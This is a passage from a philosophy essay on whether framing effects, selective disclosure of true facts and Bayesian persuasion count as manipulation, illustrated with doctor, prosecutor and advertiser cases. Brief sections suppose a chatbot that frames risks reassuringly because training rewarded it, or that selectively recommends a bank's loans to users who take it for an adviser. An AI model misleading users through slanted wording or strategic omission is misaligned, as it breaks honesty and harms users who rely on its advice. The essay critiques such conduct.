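Other researchers have usually found the same effect, though a smaller one. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. They found a standardized effect size of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. Kühberger also cites an analysis of more than 40 similar studies, in which 63 per cent of people chose the sure option when it was described in terms of gains and 41 per cent when it was described in terms of losses. That is a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981.

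Wording may influence people even when the subject is serious and familiar. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 how their state should relax its COVID restrictions. The wording made a difference of only about 5 points, which was not statistically significant, but most of the 11 other pandemic estimates that Gaines collected did show the effect. In his own survey, the gap was about 20 points among the 134 people who knew someone who had died of COVID. That group was too small for a firm conclusion, but the result does not support the idea that people who take the problem seriously are immune to framing.

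A more effective remedy is to describe the sure option fully. When the political scientist James Druckman told people that 200 would be saved and 400 would die, the effect disappeared. Kühberger points out that the original problem gives both possible results of the gamble, but for the sure option it mentions only the 200 survivors and not the other 400 people.

So readers may never have understood the two versions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, just as someone with three children can truthfully say that she has two. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that this kind of ambiguity might explain most or all of the effect. Joe and Leif (2013) tested his suggestion in *Exactly* and found that the effect survived more precise wording. This ambiguity is therefore probably not the main explanation, though people may read other things into the wording.

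### What a speaker's wording reveals

A speaker has to choose among many ways of reporting a fact, and the choice is rarely random. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. "90 per cent survive" and "10 per cent die" are logically equivalent, but a doctor saying the first is a different event from a doctor saying the second, and a patient may draw different conclusions from each.

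In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe experiments on how people choose their words. In one, participants rolled a die six times. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, while others had a die with five white sides and one black. When black came up three times out of six, 83 per cent of those with mostly white dice described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36 per cent of those with mostly black dice. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected.

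Listeners pick up on this habit. People with one full and one empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full when the researchers asked for "a half-empty cup" than when they asked for "a half-full cup". McKenzie and Nelson had found similar patterns in 2003, for both cups of water and medical treatments. A patient who hears about a treatment's death rate can therefore reasonably suspect that the rate is higher than usual.

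In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017), Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether such inferences alone could produce a framing effect. Students rated a basketball player's value to a team at 4.93 out of 10 if they read that he made 40 per cent of his shots, but at 3.42 if they read that he missed 60 per cent. Other students read one of these descriptions and estimated what percentage of shots a typical player makes. Those who read about shots made guessed 42 per cent, and those who read about misses guessed 49 per cent.

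The researchers then passed these guesses on to other students, who all read that the player made 40 per cent and missed 60 per cent. These students rated him at 5.50 on average if their guess came from someone in the "made" group and 4.46 if it came from someone in the "missed" group. The guesses alone produced a gap of about one point, compared with a point and a half for the original framing. In a second experiment, the framing of a player's record had less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what was typical.

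This is good evidence that inference can cause framing effects, but it doesn't show that inference causes all of them. Many researchers prefer the simpler explanation that "lean" sounds nicer than "fat" and so makes people like the beef more. Both processes could occur in the same person.

### A patient who reasons correctly

A patient can reason correctly and still be misled, as a numerical example shows. A treatment counts as good here if its survival rate is better than usual for the illness. Suppose doctors say "90 per cent survive" with probability 0.8 when they think a treatment is good, and with probability 0.3 when they don't. Otherwise they say "10 per cent die". A patient who trusts her doctor's judgement starts out thinking the treatment is as likely to be good as not.

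If she hears "90 per cent survive", the probability that the treatment is good becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

If she hears "10 per cent die", it becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 0.22.

She would be wrong to ignore the wording. Suppose patients like her accept a treatment whenever the probability that it is good exceeds 0.6. Out of 100 treatments, half good and half poor, they would accept 40 good and 15 poor treatments, and turn down 10 good and 35 poor ones.

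Now suppose her surgeon says "90 per cent survive" about every treatment with that survival rate, because he likes patients to agree. His wording gives her no information, so she should stay at 0.5. But she doesn't know this, so she moves to 0.73 and accepts. Patients like her would accept all 50 of his poor treatments. Her reasoning is as good as before, and her only error is a false belief about how he chooses his words. She is in much the same position as Bianca, who reasoned well from planted evidence.

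Suspicion helps her only up to a point. If she knows that half of all surgeons always choose the favourable wording, hearing that wording should move her only to about 0.58, and she won't accept on that basis alone. Hearing "10 per cent die" still moves her to 0.22, because only the other surgeons ever say it. Surgeons who always choose the favourable wording therefore make it harder for honest ones to convey good news. An honest surgeon can avoid this problem by telling her the usual survival rate, so she doesn't have to guess it from his wording.

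The example assumes that the patient adjusts her beliefs by the right amount, but the experiments mostly show only that people adjust in a reasonable direction. A patient whose belief went from 0.5 to 0.95 on hearing "90 per cent survive" would be overreacting badly to real information, and a surgeon who relied on that overreaction would be exploiting a flaw in her reasoning.

Wording may also carry information in the disease problem. In unpublished experiments that Sher and McKenzie describe, people read a full description of both programmes, said which they preferred and then described the programmes for a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who began with no idea of the speaker's preference could infer a 63 per cent chance that the speaker favoured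 the sure option after hearing "saved", and a 27 per cent chance after hearing "die".

It is less clear that the listener should care about the speaker's preference. A patient can learn from her doctor's opinion because he knows more about the treatment. In the disease problem, the scientists' estimates are supposed to be exact, so the listener learns nothing more about what will happen from the speaker's preference. She might still treat it as advice from someone who has thought about the choice for longer. Sher and McKenzie say the evidence is too limited for a serious verdict. In their experiment, most people also described the gamble using both lives saved and deaths, while each version of the original problem uses only one.

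### Gorin's two doctors

In Gorin's case of the ninety-year-old patient, Dr Rasmussin thinks it would be futile to treat Ms Jackson. Her ailment is curable and isn't life-threatening, but she probably has no more than six months to live, and he would rather treat someone younger or healthier. Ms Jackson thinks nothing is futile if it might improve her health or extend her life, and she insists on the treatment. He has already decided not to provide it but doesn't want to hurt her by explaining why, so he describes the risk in terms of deaths, and she "refuses" the treatment.

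Gorin assumes that Ms Jackson would have kept insisting on the treatment if she had heard that 90 per cent survive. He concludes that she decided irrationally by her own standards, because she responded to how the risk was presented rather than to its size. But a one-in-ten chance of dying is a serious reason not to treat an ailment that won't kill her, especially if she wants to live as long as possible. The mention of deaths may have made her notice a good reason she had overlooked, as the film did for the driver who texted at the wheel.

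Or she may have inferred that her doctor considered the treatment unusually dangerous. That inference would be sensible but false, because he opposed the treatment on the grounds of her life expectancy and the cost. He also let her believe that the decision was hers. So he could have manipulated her even if she was not susceptible to any bias. Gorin leaves open whether the doctor acted wrongly.

In the case of the severely depressed patient, Gorin describes the framing effect as a kind of proxy for the patient's rational capacities. He argues that the manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because the patient is not responsive enough to reasons and because the doctor is steering her towards something she has good reason to do from her own point of view.

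The second reason depends on the doctor being right about what the patient would want. If the patient said last year, when she was well, that she would want this treatment, the doctor has strong evidence. If they have never discussed it, the doctor may be mistaking her own judgement for the patient's considered judgement. The first reason can't make up for that, since a patient who can't respond well to reasons will also have difficulty objecting.

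It is also doubtful that this doctor manipulates anyone. Depression may make the patient dwell on the deaths, in which case talking about survivors directs her attention to where it should be. On Noggle's 1996 account that isn't manipulative, because the doctor is trying to improve the patient's state of mind. Gorin objects that this account leaves no room for manipulation that aims at what the manipulator thinks is best. Sher and McKenzie's work suggests that if the doctor thinks the treatment is good and her choice of words conveys that, she has made an honest recommendation. It would more clearly be manipulation if she expected the patient to agree only because "survive" is a more cheerful word than "die".

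### Frames as reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better, such as framing a risk or placing a cafeteria's healthy food at eye level. Critics say that nudges bypass reasoning, and defenders often concede this but reply that other influences would bypass it anyway. In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy rejects this shared assumption and argues that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a mental mechanism that exists to respond to reasons of that kind. On this view, a patient encouraged by "90 per cent survive" has responded to an implicit recommendation, even if she couldn't say so.

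*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. The paper examines statements such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which seem to make boys the standard. Across two experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to be influenced by them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if framing worked only on careless readers.

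But the same study also shows that people can pick up a hint without having a good reason to believe it. The participants had read a report of evidence that girls and boys perform equally well. Among those who did not cite the statements of equality as an influence on their judgement, 77 per cent said that boys were naturally better when the statements used boys as the standard, compared with 35 per cent when they used girls. Those who said boys were better may have been right to infer that the writer thought so, but they had little reason to trust this hint over the evidence they had read.

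A more general objection to Levy is that a mechanism can be good at detecting reasons and still respond to a fake one. When the surgeon always says "90 per cent survive", his patient's mind may be working properly, but he has given her no reason to think that the treatment is better than usual. So even if Levy's argument shows that the surgeon hasn't bypassed her reasoning, he may still have manipulated her.

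It is also hard to know whether a frame works as a recommendation or just by sounding pleasant. One test would be to tell people that a coin toss had decided the wording. Anyone who was treating the wording as advice should then ignore it. If the effect were just as strong, it would be hard to argue that people were responding to a reason.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez offers another defence of framing effects, using an example from Greek tragedy that Kühberger summarises. Agamemnon must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis so that his fleet can sail to Troy. He can see the killing as obeying Artemis or as murdering his daughter. Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally value an act differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both describe the same act, because each description brings out different reasons.

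Agamemnon would be missing something if he thought of the killing in only one of these ways. But he has to act, and he can't both obey Artemis and spare Iphigenia. If he prefers obeying Artemis to abandoning the voyage, and abandoning the voyage to murdering his daughter, his preferences don't settle what he should do. It may be reasonable for him to feel torn, but not to let his choice depend on which description an adviser happened to mention last.

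Kühberger doubts that Bermúdez's argument applies to descriptions such as "70 per cent success" and "30 per cent failure". Obeying a goddess and murdering a child are different considerations, but the successes and failures are two parts of a single statistic. The argument works better for political framing. A speaker can describe aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending, and a voter should think about both.

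### Some frame is unavoidable

A doctor who tells a patient about a risk has to mention survival or death, and if she mentions both, one has to come first. Some defenders of nudges conclude that deliberately choosing the order or wording isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a counterexample in which Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Jones can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

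The story refutes the argument but doesn't show that deliberate framing is wrong. Jones bumped his rival to harm him. If he had bumped a stranger out of the way of a falling suitcase, nobody would complain. Whether the bump is wrong depends on what he was trying to do to the other passenger, not on the crowd.

Doctors can also do more about framing than the argument implies. Druckman's result suggests that giving both figures can remove much of the influence of the wording, even though one of them still has to come first. A doctor could also follow a fixed rule, such as always giving the number of deaths first, so that her opinion of a treatment never affects the order. But she would have to tell her patients about the rule, because a patient who didn't know about it might still take "10 per cent die" as a warning.

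Patients can also counter the effect of framing. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude that framing is powerful but that its effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or for others. A patient needs no medical knowledge to convert 10 per cent deaths into 90 per cent survivors, but she does have to think of doing it, and a doctor who is counting on the effect hopes she won't.

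### What a user can infer from a chatbot's wording

A patient who asks a chatbot about an operation may read its answer as she would read a doctor's. That makes sense only if the chatbot's wording varies with the quality of the treatment roughly as a doctor's does. It might, because language models learn from the writing of people who chose their words for ordinary human reasons. But a model could favour "survive" rather than "die" whatever the treatment if its training rewarded reassuring answers or a company that sells the operation instructed it to.

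Suppose a chatbot says "90 per cent survive" with probability 0.8 when a treatment is better than usual and 0.75 when it is not. Its wording is then very weak evidence, and should raise the user's probability that the treatment is better than usual only from 0.5 to about 0.52. If she assumes that the chatbot chooses words as the doctors in the earlier example do, she will raise it to 0.73, so she can be misled without anyone intending it.

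Developers could measure these probabilities by asking a model about many treatments with a 90 per cent survival rate, some better than usual for the illness and some worse, and counting how often it mentions survivors or deaths. They would also have to vary the questions, because a model that is asked how many patients die will probably answer in terms of deaths, which reflects only how the user put the question. She can avoid this problem by asking how many patients survive, how many die and what the usual figures are for her illness.

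## Choosing which true facts to tell

A doctor chooses both how to describe a risk and which risks to mention, and the second choice gives her far more control over what the patient believes. Selective disclosure means telling only truths, chosen because they favour one conclusion. A car dealer does this when he mentions the new tyres and the careful previous owner but not the faulty gearbox.

This kind of influence is a hard case for the irrationality requirement, because the dealer gives true reasons and the buyer may weigh them correctly. If she makes a mistake, it is about what she wasn't told.

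### Anna's silence

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to change his mind because of them, so she avoids mentioning them.

Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it, which he considers necessary and sufficient.

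| Condition | What it requires | A case that doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive aim | The influencer is trying to convince the target of something | Anna omits the facts only to avoid wasting time on red herrings |
| Sincere thesis | The influencer thinks it is true and rationally justified | Anna argues for a position she believes is false |
| Misleading evidence | The influencer knows a true fact that the target might take as important evidence against it | Anna has never heard of the facts |
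| Deliberate suppression | The influencer chooses not to mention the fact, for fear that it will mislead the target | Anna has five minutes and spends them on her best arguments |
| Innocent expectations | The target has no compelling reason to expect the omission | A lawyer leaves out a defendant's past misconduct, and the jury knows that the rules restrict such evidence |

Anna can lead with her strongest points without manipulating Bob, but disclosing the awkward facts only in small print doesn't clear her of manipulation. Lack of time also becomes a weaker excuse for leaving facts out the longer they talk.

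Breakey argues that Anna's conduct is manipulation partly by citing a dictionary definition of the word, playing upon someone by "artful, unfair, or insidious means". That doesn't settle much, because the dispute is about whether Anna treats Bob unfairly. His better argument is that she predicts how Bob will reason and controls the information he reasons from, without his noticing.

If Breakey is right, Anna's case is a problem for Noggle's 1996 account. She thinks the facts about fetal development are irrelevant, so in her view she is keeping Bob's attention on what matters, and Noggle would have to say that she isn't acting manipulatively.

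A defender of the irrationality requirement can argue that Bob makes a different mistake. He presumably assumes that Anna would mention anything she knew he would find important. That assumption is false, and her plan depends on it, even if she has never thought about it. So the case fits the widest version of the requirement, though not the structural one.

### What Bob could complain about

Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob even if her position on abortion is correct. Bob agreed to a discussion, and he would want to decide using all the evidence he considers relevant. Anna's strategy would fail if she announced it, so she can't claim he consented to it.

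Anna also fails to respect Bob as a thinker. She could have raised the facts and explained why they don't matter, but she decided that he couldn't be trusted with them and did part of his reasoning for him. Breakey adds that even if Anna reasons better than Bob, that gives her no right to run his life. He also argues that Bob's choices are less his own when they are based on a belief she has shaped.

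Her silence may not serve her purpose for long, either. Bob has never heard the case against his new belief, so he may drop it the first time someone else mentions fetal development. He may then stop trusting Anna about other things. And Anna could be wrong about abortion, in which case she has missed a chance to learn that from him.

One reply is that Anna at least gave Bob reasons. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, takes as a premise that offering people reasons on moral matters is an essential way of recognising their rational agency. By that standard, Anna treats Bob better than someone who tries to change his mind with sad music. But Breakey points out that selective argument is in one respect worse than a catchy jingle. A shopper who hears the jingle can take a deep breath and think about whether she really wants the product. If Bob takes a deep breath and thinks about abortion,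 he will still be relying on the facts Anna chose to tell him.

The fact that Bob could have looked things up is also a weak answer. He could check a liar's statements too, and he has no reason to search for something he doesn't know is missing.

Breakey accepts that good consequences might justify rational manipulation in rare emergencies. He rejects a broader defence by the philosopher Stephen John, who argues that laypeople have a false, idealised picture of how science works, and so wrongly doubt results when they learn about normal scientific practices, such as excluding some data sets. John gives the example of "climategate", a controversy over climate scientists' emails, and concludes that experts have ethical reason to keep such practices hidden.

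The example supports John less than it seems to, because the scientists did not choose to release those emails, and some readers may have reacted to the apparent secrecy as much as to the contents. Breakey's practical warning applies here, because people who discover that experts have been hiding things from them for their own good are likely to trust those experts less.

### True statements about a closed shop

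Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, ask a broader question, which is whether rational persuasion can be pro tanto wrong, whether or not it is manipulation. They begin with conditions strict enough that nobody can dismiss their examples as non-rational influence in disguise. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if:

1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude;
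2. A does so only by giving B reasons for adopting it;
3. B adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of this.

The second condition excludes threats and bribes, as well as anything subliminal, since only explicitly stating a reason counts as giving it. The third excludes accidents, where you change someone's mind while giving them reasons, but not by means of those reasons. For example, you might phone a friend to tell her that her phone is insecure, and she might decide to replace it because she can barely hear you.

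In one of Mitchell and Douglas's cases, Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. The woman he asks has just walked past and seen that it is unexpectedly closed, but she wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it is normally open at this time, that the sign in the window says so, that today is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has spoken to mentioned a closure. Every statement is true and is good evidence that the shop is open, so Charles sets off for it.

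Mitchell and Douglas list five features that can make an influence wrongful: interfering with someone's autonomy, leading them into a mistake, treating them as less than an equal, harming them, and lacking the standing to influence them. Charles is led into a mistaken belief, wastes a walk, and arguably has less control over his afternoon. He meets all four conditions for rational persuasion, so giving him only reasons doesn't excuse her.

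Rational persuasion may also be wrong because the persuader lacks standing. Suppose a woman has just found out that she is pregnant and wants time to think, and a slight acquaintance immediately presses excellent arguments on her for one of the options. Mitchell and Douglas think the acquaintance acts wrongly because it isn't her place to intervene. Most people would call this meddling, not manipulation. So showing that rational persuasion can be wrong isn't enough to show that it can be manipulative, though the case of the woman who misled Charles may well be an example of manipulative rational persuasion.

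Charles may have reasoned well. Someone who knew that the shop was closed would normally say so, and he could reasonably infer from her answer that she didn't know. People misled by selective evidence on larger questions are sometimes more at fault. Mitchell and Douglas describe an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues in which participants learned of a petition disputing human-caused climate change, with 31,000 signatures supposedly from scientists. The participants lowered their estimates of how many scientists accept that humans are changing the climate. When the researchers also told participants that 97 per cent of climate experts accept this, the two effects roughly cancelled out. But 31,000 signatures are weak evidence about a consensus unless one knows how many scientists didn't sign, and a participant could have noticed this without knowing anything about the climate.

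### A different case for every voter

Mills describes a politician who talks about jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood and mentions his support for gay rights only to a gay and lesbian group. He doesn't tell that group he plans to cut AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because nobody can cover every policy at every event. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he leaves out the cuts because they would lose him votes, not because he is choosing the topics each audience cares about most. The gay and lesbian group may care as much about medical research as about rights.

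*A Too Intimate Internet* (Mitchell, 2024) develops the point with a more scrupulous candidate called Peter. Peter doesn't lie, make false promises or appeal to prejudice, and he has good arguments for all his policies. But he uses data about voters to show each of them only the arguments most likely to persuade them.

Mitchell thinks Peter violates the philosopher Paul Grice's norm that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. If a driver asks you the way to the station and you say it is at the end of the next road, without adding that he can't drive down that road because it is one-way, you have told the truth but misled him. Similarly, a voter who sees only Peter's arguments about schools will assume he would have mentioned anything else he cared about, and so will get a false idea of what kind of candidate he is.

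Peter could answer that adverts have to be short. Mitchell points out that an online campaign shows people the same message again and again, so Peter could vary the message without making anyone read more.

Still, voters probably don't take a political advert for a complete statement. Breakey gives politicians as an example of people we expect to present one side. A voter is more likely to assume that her neighbours are seeing roughly the same campaign. If Peter puts a poster on the high street, his opponents can answer it, and she can notice that he is promising other people something she dislikes. Targeting removes both protections, so although his omissions are no larger than an ordinary politician's, hardly anyone can notice them.

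Mitchell and Douglas cite two studies of how well targeting works in practice. One found that targeted Facebook adverts in the 2018 Texas midterm elections had almost no overall effect on turnout, although adverts about abortion raised turnout among women in competitive districts by 1.86 percentage points. The other found that the benefits of targeting were limited and depended on context.

Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, blames environments that encourage people to rely on their own general reasoning where they would need expertise. Someone who wants a healthier diet, for example, goes online and finds one camp recommending fat and another recommending carbohydrates. Each cites real studies about which blood marker matters. She can't tell which studies are stronger, so she may follow whichever camp reached her first, perhaps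 with serious consequences for her health.

Marin is right that this can happen even if nobody is hiding anything, since both camps may sincerely be telling the dieter all they know. Mitchell and Douglas partly agree, because they also think the internet's size, speed and reach make wrongful persuasion more likely or more harmful. But the online setting can't be the whole explanation, since a woman on a street corner misled Charles without any technology. The dieter also reasons less well than Charles. If she feels sure of her diet because of the order in which she watched some videos, she is overconfident, and that failure of reason can happen without any influencer planning it.

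### Advocates and advisers

Whether selective disclosure misleads a listener depends on what she has a right to expect. Breakey describes several ways she might have fair warning that the speaker is being selective. Someone may have told her the rules, as judges do with juries. The speaker's job may be to argue for one side, as a salesperson's is. The argument may be so hostile that nobody would expect help from the other person. Or the speaker's expertise may make the omission obvious, as when a science teacher doesn't go through the evidence for conspiracy theories.

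The cases in between are harder. A newspaper columnist may have a clear political leaning, but he isn't obliged to defend it, and fair-minded columnists discuss the other side's best arguments. A doctor recommending a treatment can reasonably stick to medical science, but she needs the patient's informed consent, so the patient may expect to hear anything that would matter to him. If your best friend sells cars, you may think the friendship comes before the job, and he may think you know how he earns his living. Breakey believes rational manipulation is possible in all these cases, because the listener has some reason to expect frankness.

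An advocate also differs from an adviser in having an opponent who presents the other side. A defence lawyer calls only the witnesses who help her client, but the prosecutor calls the others, and the jury hears both. A financial adviser has no such opponent. Her client pays her partly so that he won't have to research the other side himself, and if she doesn't mention a fund's high fees, probably nobody else will. A listener therefore has the strongest claim to hear both sides when the speaker has offered to help her decide and no one else is likely to supply what the speaker leaves out.

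So calling oneself an advocate also isn't a complete defence. A lawyer facing a defendant who has no lawyer, or an advertiser whose customers never hear from a rival, takes advantage of being allowed to argue one side when no one is really arguing the other. The customers know that the advertiser has left something out, but not what it is.

People who ask a chatbot whether to switch mortgages probably think of it as an adviser. If a bank has instructed it to recommend the bank's own loans, it is acting as an advocate, as it does in experiments where researchers tell it to argue for one side. A notice that the chatbot works for the bank would give users fair warning, but they would still have to find the facts it left out. Until now, choosing facts to suit each listener has taken people a lot of work. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) describes the worry that AI will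 let governments and firms manipulate beliefs at almost no cost.

### Five tests out of ten

A numerical example shows how far selection can change the beliefs of a listener who makes no mistakes. Suppose a company claims that its supplement improves sleep. A test comes out favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The company runs ten tests, gets five favourable results, and publishes only those five. A customer initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false.

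Each favourable result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the customer takes the five results at face value, the odds become

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6 to 1,

which is a probability of 7.6 / 8.6 ≈ 0.88. Each unfavourable result multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.6, which exactly undoes one favourable result. A customer who knew about all ten tests would therefore stay at 0.5.

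She is wrong to conclude 0.88 if she knows that the company ran ten tests and picked the best. But if she has good reason to believe that it ran five tests and published them all, 0.88 is the correct answer. The correct answer for other customers depends on how common they think such selection is.

| What the customer believes | Probability she should give the claim |
|---|---|
| The company ran five tests and published all of them | 0.88 |
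| One company in ten runs ten tests and publishes only the favourable ones, and the rest run five and publish all | 0.75 |
| Half of companies do each | 0.57 |
| The company ran ten tests and published every favourable one | 0.50 |

Even a slight suspicion that the company is selecting its results matters a lot here, because five favourable results out of five are rare. An honest company gets them only 8 per cent of the time if its claim is true, and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. A company that runs ten tests gets exactly five favourable results to publish 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the supplement works.

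So the customer at 0.88 may have a reasonable but false belief about how the company chooses what to publish, and she may reason correctly from it. Her case is like Bianca's, except that nobody has forged anything.

Whether her belief is reasonable depends on who is speaking. She would be naive to assume that a company selling sleeping pills discloses everything, but not naive to assume that her doctor does. One remedy is to tell readers how many tests were run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) mention in *Bayesian Persuasion* that major biomedical journals consider a randomised clinical trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. A reader who sees that ten trials were registered and only five published can ask what the other five found.

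### What a listener should make of silence

A customer in the last row of the table knows that the company ran ten tests and would have published any good result, so she can work out that the five missing results were bad without seeing them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed situations like this, in which a speaker must tell the truth but may leave things out. If listeners are suspicious enough of silence, the speaker ends up disclosing everything.

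Suppose every restaurant has a hygiene grade from 1 to 5, and the grades are equally common. An owner can display the certificate or hide it, but can't forge one. If diners assume that a restaurant with no certificate on show is average, they will treat it as a 3, so owners with a 4 or 5 will display theirs. The restaurants still hiding their grades then average 2, so owners with a 3 do better by displaying too. The rest average 1.5, so those with a 2 also display theirs. In the end only restaurants with a 1 have no reason to display their certificates, and diners can infer that a hidden grade is a 1.

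This depends on diners knowing that every owner has a certificate, on displaying one costing nothing, and on everyone agreeing that a higher grade is better. The argument doesn't help Bob, because he doesn't know that Anna has information about fetal development he would want to hear. It also doesn't help a customer who can't tell how many tests a company ran.

People don't distrust silence enough, even when it is easy to interpret. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of what they hadn't been told.

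The informed players also stated what they thought the others would do. These beliefs were accurate on average and closely related to how much the players withheld. So the withholding was deliberate, and players who withheld bad news were generally right about how the others would respond.

This kind of selective disclosure does work through a failure of reason. If only restaurants with a grade of 1 or 2 hide their certificates, and a diner treats those restaurants as a 2.5, she overrates them by a whole grade on average. She could have worked out why the certificate was missing, but the owner is counting on her not to. Bob and the trusting customer, by contrast, lack the information they need to draw the right conclusion.

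The role of feedback in the experiment is not very reassuring, because people outside it may not get any. A diner who doesn't fall ill may never learn the restaurant's grade, and a voter may never learn what a candidate left out. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". That would help the diner, but requiring every restaurant to display its certificate would help her more, because she wouldn't have to infer anything.

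### Convicting thirty innocent people

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker can steer even a listener who knows the speaker's strategy and updates her beliefs perfectly. Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

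The judge acquits everyone if she has no evidence, because each defendant is probably innocent, and convicts the guilty 30 per cent if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. He must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

Let q be the share of innocent defendants whom the investigation makes look guilty. When the result points to guilt, the judge puts the probability of guilt at

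0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 when 0.7q is at most 0.3, so the prosecutor can set q as high as 3/7. The judge then convicts all the guilty defendants and 3/7 of the innocent ones, or 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all defendants.

For example, the prosecutor might check only whether the defendant was in town on the night of the crime. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones were in town, and so were 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts these 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. Fingerprints might have separated the guilty from the innocent, but the prosecutor never asks for them.

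The prosecutor can get at most 60 per cent of defendants convicted, because a rational judge's beliefs have to average out to the 0.3 she started with (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). If she required a probability of 0.9 before convicting, he could win at most 0.3 / 0.9, or 33 per cent. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains when the judge is extremely averse to losses, such as those from convicting the innocent, but only if he doesn't underestimate her aversion. If he designs the investigation for a judge who needs 0.5 and she turns out to need 0.6, she will acquit everyone.

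The prosecutor also needs to know what share of defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants, which is compatible with different rates of guilt. Real persuaders are usually more like this inexperienced prosecutor, so the 60 per cent is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

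The prosecutor chooses what to find out rather than what to tell. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that a prosecutor must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. But Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor can withhold some of what he learns, provided that he publicly decides how much to learn and the judge can verify whatever he reveals. If he checked where the defendant was and did not report the result, she would assume that it was bad for his case, just as a wise diner assumes the worst when a certificate is missing.

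### Did the prosecutor manipulate the judge?

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a speaker who chooses what information a listener gets "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", but economists often use "manipulate" loosely. On most of the philosophical accounts, the speaker doesn't manipulate the judge in their example. He hides nothing about his strategy, so he doesn't meet Susser and colleagues' definition. The judge expects him to be selective, so he doesn't meet Breakey's last condition. Noggle would struggle to find a faulty mental state in the judge, because when she thinks a defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, she is right.

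The implication of Renzo's account is less clear. In 30 cases out of 100, the judge appears to have reason to convict someone she actually has reason to acquit, and the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce this mismatch. In that respect he resembles Al, who gave Bianca evidence against an innocent man. But unlike Bianca, who had no idea that anything was wrong, the judge knows that half the people she convicts are innocent and concludes that she can do no better with the evidence she has.

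Barnhill says that the partner who asks the children about camping changes the other parent's situation rather than their mind. It is harder to exempt the prosecutor on the same grounds. The children's disappointment gave the other parent a new reason to go, but the prosecutor has limited the evidence that the judge needs to do her job. She gets 70 verdicts out of 100 right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

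The thirty innocent people the prosecutor gets convicted have a complaint against him, and so does the public that employs him to seek justice. Neither complaint depends on a flaw in the judge's reasoning. She knows his aim, believes nothing false about his method and draws the right conclusion from every result, so if he manipulates her, what makes it manipulation must be something in his conduct.

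Tadepalli writes in *Bayesian Persuasion*, an essay with the same title as Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper, that warnings about persuasive AI brought their model to mind. A developer resembles the prosecutor in one way, because it can decide in advance how a system will select evidence and then apply that policy to millions of conversations. But unlike the judge, who knows how the prosecutor chose his investigation, a user seldom knows how a chatbot chooses its facts. The user is therefore more like the customer who saw five good tests and never heard about the rest.

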